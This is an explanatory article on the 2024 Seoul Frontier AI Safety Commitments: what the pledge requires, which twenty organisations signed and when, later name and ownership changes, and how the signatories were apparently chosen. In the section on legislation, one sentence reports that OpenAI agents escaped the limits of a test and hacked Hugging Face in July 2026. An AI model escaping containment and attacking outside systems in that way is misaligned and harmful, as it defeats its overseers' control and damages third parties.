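# Who signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and who did not

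## What did a company agree to by signing?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments, are a voluntary pledge by AI developers. Signatories, meaning the organisations on the British government's published list, promise to assess the severe risks of their most capable models, to set in advance the level of risk they would not accept, and to publish how they do this. The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024 and named sixteen organisations that had agreed to it. Four more joined in February 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, the purpose was to get developers to identify red lines for worrying capabilities early and to plan what they would do if a model crossed one.

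### The summit in Seoul

The Seoul summit was the second in a series of international meetings on AI. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to that meeting, named two kinds of risk for discussion, misuse (such as help with a biological or cyber attack) and loss of control over advanced systems. One of the meeting's five objectives was to work out what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer. The Seoul commitments addressed that objective six months later.

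Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The UK government announced the company pledge in a press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, which also outlines the programme. On the first day, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired an online session for world leaders. On the second, ministers from the two countries chaired a session with other governments, the European Union, the United Nations, companies and researchers.

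The company pledge was separate from the agreements governments made in Seoul. Twenty-seven nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, as the UK government announced when the summit closed. Governments also signed a Seoul Declaration, but China did not, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. A developer could agree to the company pledge even if its government had not signed the Declaration, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI agreed to it.

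### Three outcomes and eight undertakings

The pledge is about two pages long. It has a preamble, three "outcomes" with eight numbered undertakings under them, and a few definitions. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the full text.

The only promise with a deadline is in the preamble, where each signatory promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, the AI Action Summit in France. It took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, so the first sixteen signatories had a little under nine months. A safety framework is a public document in which a developer explains how it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, which results would be unacceptable, and what it would do about them.

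Such documents already existed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, dates the first of them to September 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* traces the Seoul commitments to the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted before the summit. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) observes that the other signatories were in effect promising to write something with the same core elements. Signing therefore required less new work from those three developers than from a company that had never written a framework.

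In the preamble, the signatories also affirm a list of current good practices, including red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its faults), protecting unreleased models from theft, rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities, helping users to recognise AI-generated images and sound, and reporting publicly what a model can and cannot do. None of these has a deadline or a measure of how much is enough. The signatories promise only "to work toward" sharing information, for instance. The published framework therefore became the usual test of whether a signatory had kept its word, since an outsider can at least see whether the document exists.

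Five of the eight undertakings fall under the first outcome, managing risk. Under paragraph I, a signatory agrees to assess the risks of its models before it deploys them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work.

Paragraph II concerns thresholds, set in advance, beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the developer had adequately reduced it. Anthropic's framework, which METR quotes, sets one at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. If a model crosses that threshold, Anthropic can continue the project but must apply stronger safeguards. This fits the wording of the pledge, under which the risk is intolerable only if it isn't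 adequately reduced.

Signatories have to explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. They have wide freedom over what to measure and where to set the limit, so two signatories may both satisfy paragraph II with very different thresholds. The text allows thresholds based on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert session at the Paris summit, explains why a single number would be hard to agree on. The American aviation regulator can require that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier AI, by contrast, is new and constantly changing, there are few past accidents to count, and one general-purpose model has a great many uses.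 Some participants were not convinced, and pointed out that the nuclear industry was also young when it began to discuss thresholds. In the meantime, many developers use capability thresholds because they can test for capabilities.

Under paragraph III, a signatory agrees to explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing how a model behaves or by guarding its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model. Under paragraph V, it agrees to keep investing in its ability to meet these commitments.

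Paragraph IV contains the most demanding sentence of the pledge. A signatory sets out what it will do if a model's risks reach a threshold and, "in the extreme", commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can bring the risks back below that threshold. The developer both sets the threshold and judges whether the remaining risk is below it, so a company that sets a high threshold or is confident in its safeguards may never have to stop. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong pre-commitment, but it overstates the effect in saying that the pledge ensures that preventing an emergency comes before commercial pressure to deploy. Not every company that wrote a framework included the full promise. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had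 conditions for halting development.

Paragraph VI is the only commitment under the second outcome, accountability, which here means accountability within the company. Signatories agree to follow the first five commitments and to assign people and money to that work.

The third outcome is transparency. Under paragraph VII, a signatory tells the public how it is carrying out the other commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company makes this judgment too. It should still share the information it withholds from the public with "trusted actors", including its home government, "as appropriate". Under paragraph VIII, signatories explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing their models and their adherence to their own frameworks,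 so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

### "Frontier AI" and "home governments"

Two definitions at the end of the text matter a good deal for the reading of the list of names.

In the commitments, frontier AI means very capable general-purpose models or systems that can do many different kinds of task and are at least as capable as "the most advanced models". The wording is almost unchanged from the Bletchley summit, where the British government wrote of "today's most advanced models". Without the word "today's", the standard rises as models improve, so a model that was at the frontier in May 2024 can fall outside the definition a year later because competitors have released better ones.

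Taken literally, the definition is also very narrow, since few models match the best at any given time. A looser reading would include models that come close, but the text gives no computing-power threshold or benchmark score to determine how close they must be, and nobody is responsible for deciding.

All references to models and systems in the pledge "pertain to frontier AI models or systems only", so an organisation could sign while having no model that the duties covered. It would then have nothing to assess under paragraph I or halt under paragraph IV unless it later caught up with the leaders. Magic, a Californian start-up that joined in 2025, promised in its policy to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before deploying "frontier coding models", which seems to describe a plan for future models. When Nvidia joined, MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, described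 it as principally a hardware developer. To join, neither company had to show that it had a frontier model, so its signature is not evidence that it had one.

It is less clear whether such an organisation still had to publish a safety framework. Under the preamble, signatories use the framework to demonstrate that they have developed their frontier models responsibly, and a company without a frontier model could argue that it has nothing to demonstrate. The British government said in its press release that the companies "will each publish safety frameworks" if they had not already done so. Outside researchers have mostly read the commitment in the same way. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, for example, counts every signatory without a framework as having failed to honour its commitment, whatever models it had. The government's reading is better, because otherwise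 any company could avoid the commitment by describing itself as behind the frontier.

The other definition is of a signatory's home government, which is "the government of the country in which the organisation is headquartered", regardless of who owns the company or where it trains or sells its models. This means the United States for OpenAI, China for Zhipu AI, and the United Arab Emirates for G42. A company may use its home government's test results in its risk assessments. The home government may also advise on thresholds and receive information that the public does not. Thresholds should align with the international agreements that the home government has joined.

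The two governments behind the pledge therefore have little standing under it. South Korea is the home government of Naver and Samsung Electronics. Britain, which keeps the list, is not the home government of any signatory, unless the London-based Google DeepMind is counted separately from Google. British officials may well be among a company's "trusted actors", but the company decides who those actors are.

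### What signing consisted of

The text refers to "the undersigned organisations", but the public record is an announcement, with no treaty or contract behind it. It opens with a statement that the two governments "announced that the following organisations have agreed", followed by a list of names. Executives from many of the companies gave approving quotes for the press release, so they knew about the agreement.

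The commitments include no procedure for joining, for leaving, or for removing a company that does nothing to meet them. When Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI and Nvidia joined, the British government edited its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which has a one-line note dated 7 February 2025 about adding organisations to the existing list. MLex noticed the change that day and asked the technology ministry about it, but got no reply. Signatories may change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why.

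The pledge also has no penalty for breaking it and no body that checks compliance. Members of the British Parliament asked the government about compliance in July 2025. One written question, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was about what the government was doing to help ensure that signatories kept their promises. The minister Feryal Clark answered, "We expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements," and added that the AI Security Institute, the government's research body for testing advanced models, was in discussion with all the major developers. Another question, in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), was about whether the government thought Google had complied in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clark gave the same answer and welcomed Google's latest framework, but did not say whether Google had complied.

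Even a body set up to check compliance would have had trouble doing so. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria and found the commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them.

Several people who welcomed the pledge in 2024 saw it as a first step towards law. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the first international scientific report on AI safety, said in the government's press release that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to the developer xAI, hoped it would lay a foundation for domestic regulation. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, headlined its newsletter item on the news from Seoul *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance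 of AI made a case for the pledge that does not depend on enforcement, saying it would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

Britain has not yet turned the pledge into law. In January 2025 the government still intended to build on the Seoul promises by placing binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most powerful models, according to its answer in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, then asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. That November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026)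 said that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and that its AI Security Institute was not a regulator. The government plans to seek common international standards through its G20 presidency in 2027 before it introduces a dedicated law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Legal duties have come from outside the Seoul commitments. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains similar measures. The Californian law applies to any company that meets its definition of a large frontier developer, whether or not the company signed the Seoul commitments.

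## Which companies signed, and when?

Twenty organisations have agreed to the Seoul commitments. The British and South Korean governments named sixteen of them on 21 May 2024, and Britain added four on 7 February 2025. Eleven have their headquarters in the United States, three in China, two each in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each in Canada and France.

The dates in the table are when each company's name became public. A company may have agreed days or weeks earlier. The last column gives the best-known general-purpose model that each organisation had built itself by that date. Some of these choices are a matter of judgment, and the UK government's announcement names only one model, Meta's Llama 3.

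| Signatory | Date | Headquarters | Kind of organisation | Main model of its own at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 21 May 2024 | Seattle, US | Retail and cloud computing company | Titan |
| Anthropic | 21 May 2024 | San Francisco, US | AI developer | Claude 3 |
| Google (with Google DeepMind) | 21 May 2024 | Mountain View, US | Search, advertising and cloud company with a large AI laboratory | Gemini 1.5 |
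| IBM | 21 May 2024 | Armonk, US | Business software and services company | Granite |
| Inflection AI | 21 May 2024 | Palo Alto, US | AI start-up | Inflection-2.5 |
| Meta | 21 May 2024 | Menlo Park, US | Social media company | Llama 3 |
| Microsoft | 21 May 2024 | Redmond, US | Software and cloud company | Phi-3 |
| OpenAI | 21 May 2024 | San Francisco, US | AI developer | GPT-4o |
| xAI | 21 May 2024 | San Francisco Bay Area, US | AI developer | Grok-1.5 |
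| Naver | 21 May 2024 | Seongnam, South Korea | Search and internet company | HyperCLOVA X |
| Samsung Electronics | 21 May 2024 | Suwon, South Korea | Electronics and chip manufacturer | Gauss |
| G42 | 21 May 2024 | Abu Dhabi, UAE | Technology group | Jais |
| Technology Innovation Institute | 21 May 2024 | Abu Dhabi, UAE | Government research institute | Falcon 2 |
| Zhipu AI | 21 May 2024 | Beijing, China | AI developer | GLM-4 |
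| Cohere | 21 May 2024 | Toronto, Canada | AI developer for business customers | Command R+ |
| Mistral AI | 21 May 2024 | Paris, France | AI developer | Mistral Large |
| Magic | 7 February 2025 | San Francisco, US | Coding AI start-up | LTM-2-mini (a coding model) |
| Nvidia | 7 February 2025 | Santa Clara, US | Chip designer | Nemotron |
| MiniMax | 7 February 2025 | Shanghai, China | AI developer | MiniMax-Text-01 |
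| 01.AI | 7 February 2025 | Beijing, China | AI start-up | Yi-Lightning |

Google appears once because the two governments counted it as one signatory. The press release lists "Google / Google DeepMind" as a single entry, and the text of the commitments lists only "Google".

Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American. According to the press release, the companies came from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East, but Mistral was the only one from Europe. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* also listed Cohere as European, possibly because the company has an office in London. Cohere's headquarters are in Toronto, so its home government under the commitments is Canada's.

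The American companies are better known than the others, but not all of them were known for their own models. Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic and offered Anthropic's Claude to its cloud customers alongside its own Titan, which was less capable. Microsoft's main AI products ran on OpenAI's models. Its own Phi-3 models were designed to be small, and the smallest could run on a phone. IBM built Granite for business tasks such as summarising documents and writing code.

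The newsletter item *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, grouped Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Samsung with Google, Meta and OpenAI as "established leaders". The label fits the companies' size but is too generous as a description of their models, since none of the first four had its own model close to the best in May 2024.

### Zhipu AI

Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to sign. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded it in 2019, and Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, is its chief scientist. Its models are called GLM, for General Language Model. In 2022 the group released GLM-130B, an English and Chinese model with 130 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), for other researchers to download. By the time of the Seoul summit, its main model was GLM-4, released in January 2024,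 which Zhipu presented as a rival to OpenAI's GPT-4.

Free Malaysia Today's *AI summit secures safety commitments from 16 companies* named the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Xiaomi among Zhipu's investors. Alibaba and Tencent develop large models of their own but did not sign. Zhipu's signature did not commit its investors to the pledge.

In the British press release, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, wrote that the company had to put robust safety measures first as its work on artificial general intelligence went deeper. The term means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.

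### Two organisations in Abu Dhabi

The two signatories from the United Arab Emirates are based in the same city and are easy to confuse. G42 is a commercial group founded in 2018, with businesses in cloud computing, data centres and health care. It has close ties to the Emirati state, and Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in it a month before the Seoul summit.

G42's best-known model was Jais, which works in Arabic and English. Inception, a G42 company, built it with a university in Abu Dhabi and the American chip company Cerebras, and released it in August 2023. The first version had 13 billion parameters and a later one had 30 billion. Jais met a need, because most leading models had been trained on far more English than Arabic. But it was much less capable overall than GPT-4 and would not have counted as frontier AI under the commitments.

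The Technology Innovation Institute is a public research body within the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council. The British press release counted it among "16 AI tech companies", although it isn't a company. The commitments use "organisations", which covers it.

The institute is known for its Falcon models. Infosecurity Magazine described Falcon as one of the biggest large language models, which was true of Falcon 180B. That model had 180 billion parameters and was the largest language model anyone could download when it was released in September 2023. The institute then turned to smaller models. Falcon 2, released eight days before the Seoul announcement, had 11 billion parameters.

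In the press release, Najwa Aaraj, the institute's chief executive, restated its commitment to open-sourcing its language models. Open-sourcing makes one part of the pledge harder to keep. If a developer discovers a new danger in a model it runs on its own computers, it can change the safeguards or switch the model off, but it cannot do either once people have downloaded the weights. An organisation that releases its models openly therefore has to do most of its risk assessment before release. Meta and Mistral were in the same position with many of their models.

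### Naver and Samsung

Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine, along with shopping, payment and cloud services. It announced HyperCLOVA, a large language model with 204 billion parameters, in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. HyperCLOVA X followed in August 2023. Naver trained both models on a large amount of Korean text and aimed them at Korean users and businesses. American models were often weaker in Korean and in local knowledge.

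Samsung Electronics is far larger than Naver but had done less with models of its own. In November 2023 it presented Gauss, a family of models for text, code and images, and first used it for its employees' work. When it put AI features on its Galaxy S24 phones two months later, some of them ran on Google's Gemini. In 2024 Samsung mattered to the AI industry much more for its memory chips, which AI data centres need in large numbers, than for Gauss.

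The British press release has no statement from Mistral or either Korean company. Each of the other thirteen signatories has one from an executive, a founder or, in xAI's case, an adviser. The missing statements are not evidence of reluctance. Free Malaysia Today reported that Samsung's chairman, Jay Y. Lee, was due to take part in the summit.

### Mistral and Cohere

Mistral was thirteen months old when it signed. Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded it in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. It became known for small, efficient models that anyone could download, and Infosecurity Magazine introduced it with the nickname "OpenAI killer". The more capable Mistral Large, released in February 2024, was available only through Mistral and its partners, including Microsoft. Of the signatories outside the United States, Mistral had probably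 come closest to matching the leading American developers.

Cohere sells language models to businesses, which can run them on their own computers or through a cloud provider. Aidan Gomez, its chief executive, founded the company with Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang in 2019. He had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In April 2024, Cohere released Command R+ for tasks such as answering questions from a company's own documents.

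Cohere agreed to set thresholds for extreme dangers while its chief executive, Gomez, was saying in public that other problems deserved more attention. In his statement for the press release, he welcomed the industry's growing attention to "the most pressing concerns", such as misinformation, data security, bias and keeping people in control of decisions, and asked for priority to go to the risks "most likely to create problems". In an interview around the same time, which Free Malaysia Today carried, he said that discussion had moved on from long-term doomsday scenarios to practical concerns, such as how to use AI in medicine and finance.

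### Inflection, after its founders left

Inflection AI is the strangest of the sixteen signatories. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. Its product was Pi, a chatbot designed to be friendly and supportive. In early March 2024 the company released Inflection-2.5, which it said came close to GPT-4 with 40 per cent of the computing power for training.

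Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired most of the people who had built it. Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) reports that Microsoft also paid to license Inflection's models, and that its hires included Suleyman and Simonyan. Sean White became Inflection's chief executive and turned the company towards practical products for businesses, with less interest in superintelligence.

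The Seoul announcement came two months after Inflection's deal with Microsoft. Hoffman, the co-founder who had not gone to Microsoft, said in Inflection's statement that the company looked forward to discussing its safety framework at the summit in France. By then Inflection still had the right to use Inflection-2.5, but it had few of the people who could have built a successor. The rest now worked for Microsoft, which had also signed, so Microsoft's commitments applied to whatever they built next.

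### The four additions

The list stayed at sixteen companies for more than eight months. The copy that AGORA collected on 22 September 2024 has the original names. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the British government added Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI and Nvidia to the list on its page.

The government added the later signatories with much less publicity than it gave the first sixteen. The technology ministry did not answer when MLex asked about them, and the note on the government's page doesn't include their names or the dates they agreed.

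The commitments require companies to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit and set no later date for newcomers. Read literally, they gave the four newcomers three days to publish one. This was not a problem for Magic, which already had a policy.

**Magic** is a San Francisco start-up that Eric Steinberger and Sebastian De Ro founded in 2022. MLex described it as explicitly developing AGI by automating research and programming. In August 2024 it announced LTM-2-mini, a model that could take in 100 million tokens (fragments of words) at once, or about ten million lines of code. Magic had not put the model on general sale, so it has the weakest case of any signatory for having had a general-purpose model.

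Magic's AGI Readiness Policy dates from July 2024, seven months before the company appeared on the British list. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of what the signatories have published, places it directly after the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Magic wrote that it would adopt a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once its models scored above 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, which implies that it considered its models too weak to need those tests yet. Since the policy came first, Magic's signature can't be credited with producing it.

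**MiniMax** is a Shanghai company founded in December 2021 by Yan Junjie, who had worked at the Chinese computer vision company SenseTime. MLex noted that Alibaba and Tencent had invested in it, and that it made character-based chatbots and models that handle several kinds of media. Its best-known app outside China was Talkie, in which users chat with invented characters. Three weeks before joining the list, MiniMax released MiniMax-Text-01, a downloadable model with 456 billion parameters that uses about a tenth of them for each token. The model was a serious attempt to compete with the leading ones, and it gives MiniMax a better claim to a place on the list than several of the original sixteen companies had.

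Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese investor and former executive at Microsoft and Google, founded **01.AI** in Beijing in 2023. MLex called the company a specialist in open-source language models, and it built its reputation on the downloadable Yi series. But its strongest model by 2025, Yi-Lightning, was available only through the company. Yi-Lightning ranked sixth in October 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which.

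Both new Chinese signatories had signed the Chinese industry commitments two months earlier. Alibaba had not signed the Seoul commitments, but it had also invested in 01.AI and so was now an investor in all three Chinese signatories.

**Nvidia** designs most of the chips used to train and run AI models. MLex mentioned it alongside Samsung, the other chip company on the list.

Although Nvidia is a chip company, it also developed models. In June 2024 it released Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, under a licence that allowed other companies to train their own models on its output. That October it released an adapted version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which it said beat GPT-4o on several automated tests of how helpful a model's answers are. Giving such models away makes commercial sense for Nvidia because developers will usually run them on its chips. It is doubtful, however, whether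 these models counted as frontier AI under the commitments.

The signature covers only this smaller part of Nvidia's business. None of the eight commitments covers selling chips or what customers do with them, so Nvidia did not promise, by signing, to withhold chips from a developer whose models were too dangerous.

These additions raised the number of American signatories from nine to eleven and the number of Chinese signatories from one to three. No other country gained a signatory. The American share of the list slipped from 56 to 55 per cent, while the Chinese share rose from 6 to 15 per cent. MLex saw the increase in Chinese companies as the main news.

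### The list since February 2025

The British government does not seem to have added or removed any companies since. In June 2026 its page still gave 7 February 2025 as the date of the last update, and the page's update history listed only the original publication and the four additions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) also counted sixteen original companies and four later ones.

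No signatory appears to have publicly withdrawn, but this is weaker evidence of continued support than it sounds. The pledge has no procedure for leaving, so a company that had lost interest would gain little by saying so and would stay on the list. The government also did not ask signatories to renew their agreement after the Paris summit. The list records who agreed in 2024 and early 2025, and several of those organisations have changed a great deal since.

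### New names and new owners

xAI has changed the most on paper. When it signed, it was a separate company that Elon Musk had founded the year before. In March 2025 it took over X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also owned. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then announced in February 2026 that it was acquiring xAI, as Tamsut (2026), in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*, reported. One purpose of the deal was to build data centres in space.

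xAI took the name SpaceXAI five months later (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). On 4 October 2026, Musk said the company would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for people to use the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). Musk gave no date for the change (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI*).

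The new name doesn't change xAI's pledge, but the new owner might, because the commitments don't cover mergers or takeovers. SpaceX has never been on the list, and the text doesn't specify whether xAI's promise binds a parent company that now controls its money and computers. The sensible view is that the promise stays with the business that builds the Grok models, whoever owns it. But there is no procedure for updating the list, so SpaceX has never had to confirm that it agrees.

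Zhipu is a single signatory that has used even more names. It appears on the British list as "Zhipu.ai". In 2025 it adopted the name Z.ai for its international business, and a press release in TechNode's *Zhipu AI Becomes the World’s First Public Company Centered on AGI Foundation* (2026) calls it "Z.ai (formerly known as Zhipu AI)". Its legal name in English is Knowledge Atlas Technology, as Caixin Global (2026) reported when the company's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026.

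The share sale gave Zhipu much more money than it had when it signed. On the first morning of trading, investors valued it at about HK$55.5 billion ($7.1 billion), according to Caixin Global. In July 2026 it raised another HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) by selling new shares, according to its lawyers at Linklaters (2026). That was more than half of its January valuation. MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong a day after Zhipu. Both companies kept their headquarters in China, so the Chinese government remains their home government.

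OpenAI kept its name but in October 2025 turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of American company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' profits. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept control of the corporation.

### Two companies that left the race

Inflection and 01.AI changed the kind of work they do. Tech Brew reported that Inflection spent the year after the Microsoft deal on tools for businesses. By mid-2026, according to a summary on the website Note, it had returned to consumers with Pi Journeys, an assistant meant to remember the people in a user's life and help with those relationships. White, still the chief executive, was arguing that AI companies would next compete on understanding relationships and no longer on raw intelligence. A company with that aim has little reason to train a model that matches the most advanced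 ones.

01.AI had begun to move away from training the largest AI models before it was listed as a signatory. In January 2025 it set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud business, and much of the team that trained its largest models moved to Alibaba. Lee said at the time that only the biggest technology companies could afford to keep training models of that size, and that 01.AI would concentrate on smaller, cheaper ones and on applications. The British government added 01.AI to the list of signatories about a month later. In March 2025 the company introduced a platform that helps businesses use models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, which has never signed the Seoul commitments.

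## How were the companies chosen?

Neither the British nor the South Korean government appears to have published any criteria for choosing the companies. On the choice, the UK government said only, in its press release, that the sixteen "represent the most significant AI technology companies around the world". The list doesn't fit that description very well. It fits better if the organisers began with companies that had already made safety promises and then looked for others in countries not yet represented. This is an inference from the list, and no official seems to have confirmed it.

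### What officials have disclosed

Saqib Bhatti, a junior technology minister, reported on the summit to the House of Commons on 23 May 2024 and called the signatories "16 leading companies". The Conservative MP Mark Logan asked about Zhipu and the importance of keeping China involved. In the record of the debate, Bhatti answers that AI does not recognise borders and that China should be in the room, but doesn't explain why Zhipu was the Chinese company that signed. Bhatti also told MPs that companies from the UK had signed, which is wrong unless Google DeepMind counts as British.

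That September, someone used a freedom of information request to ask how Britain's AI Safety Institute had chosen whom to invite to a conference on safety frameworks it was planning in San Francisco. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024), the organisers mainly wanted employees of signatory companies who were working on the commitments, followed by researchers in related fields. The department did not explain how those companies had come to be signatories.

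The UK Government was more open about the Bletchley summit of November 2023. In its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), it promised a small meeting that would include companies "who have already done thinking in this area". Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, wrote on X that the summit would focus on the companies building the future models that posed the highest risk, as Tech Monitor reported. When an MP asked whether the Chinese genomics company BGI Group was invited, the government gave a general answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that there would be around 100 participants, including companies "at the cutting edge of frontier AI", and that it had considered national security in deciding whom to invite. After the summit, an MP asked for the invitation list. Replying for the government, Bhatti again described the companies as being at the frontier of AI.

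These criteria were for attending a meeting in Britain and may not have applied to a pledge announced six months later. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Seoul summit used the same invitation list as Bletchley. That may be true of governments, but the companies that came were different. Alibaba, the German developer Aleph Alpha and the American companies Adept and Databricks are on the UK government's list of Bletchley attendees but not on its list of Seoul participants. They may have turned down an invitation or never received one.

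The signatories were not exactly the companies that attended the Seoul summit. Fourteen of the seventeen AI developers on the list of participants signed, and the other three were Tencent, LG AI Research and SK Telecom. Zhipu and Inflection signed but are not on the list. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), the UK Government's press release on the summit's last day, mentions "top companies" from China in attendance, but Tencent is the only Chinese company on the list.

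### Invitations to Chinese companies

Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that the people who created the commitments approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit because they realised the pledge would need support from companies in the world's second frontier AI power. Singer does not identify the companies or the people who approached them.

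If this is right, nationality was one of the organisers' reasons for approaching a company, and the published list is a poor guide to who was invited. Singer refers to companies in the plural, and Zhipu was the only one of them to sign, so the organisers seem to have approached at least one other company that did not sign.

A company's place on the list shows that the two governments were willing to include it, but a company might be missing because they never asked it, because it refused, or because it could not get approval in time. Samsung's presence is therefore better evidence of how the governments chose companies than Alibaba's absence is.

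### Did the governments choose the best developers?

Technical capability can't have been the only test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be on any list of the most capable developers in May 2024, and Meta and Mistral would have a good claim too. But Samsung, IBM and the two Emirati organisations were well behind the leaders, and Inflection had lost most of its researchers.

Alibaba and DeepSeek are the usual examples of capable developers left off the list, but it would be unfair to judge the organisers' choices in the spring of 2024 by models that came out later. By January 2025 the case for both companies was strong. Singer wrote that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had beaten GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of benchmarks, and that DeepSeek had a reasoning model to compete with OpenAI's o1. But Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 four months after the Seoul summit, and DeepSeek was still little known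 outside China when the organisers were looking for signatories. Alibaba's absence is more puzzling, because it had already attended the British government's summit at Bletchley. It may have been one of the companies that were approached.

"Most significant" could also refer to a company's size or commercial importance. By that measure, Samsung, IBM and Amazon clearly belong, but Inflection and a research institute in Abu Dhabi don't. The first list also lacked Nvidia, Apple, Alibaba and Tencent. The press release emphasized that the list included companies from both of "the world's two biggest AI powers", but the only one from China was Zhipu, which ranked third there in selling language models to businesses, according to Singer.

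### Companies that had promised before

Earlier pledges explain more of the list. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made these commitments in July 2023, and all seven signed at Seoul.

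Eight more companies made the White House commitments in September 2023. Two of them, Cohere and IBM, were among the first sixteen companies to sign the Seoul commitments, and Nvidia signed in February 2025. The other five, Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, have not signed. Apple has not signed either. It made the White House commitments in July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit.

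The White House changed the scope of its commitments between the first two rounds. In July they covered models more powerful than any the industry had released, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. In September they covered models more powerful than the company's own best model, so a company far behind OpenAI could make a promise that would apply to its next model. The Seoul commitments went back to comparing models with the most advanced ones from any company, which may be why most of the September group did not sign them.

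The September group was also more mixed. Palantir sells data-analysis software and Scale AI prepares training data, while Adobe and Stability AI were known mainly for generating images. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House commitments for asking the same things of companies with very different businesses. For example, some signatories promised to protect model weights although they largely did not develop models. Cohere and IBM did build general-purpose language models, so they were more natural candidates for the Seoul commitments.

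The British government had collected its own promises at Bletchley, and press accounts of them differ. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that four major developers had agreed to let the government test their models before release, and cited a Politico report that three of them had not yet given access. The official documents describe two separate steps, neither of which involved exactly four companies.

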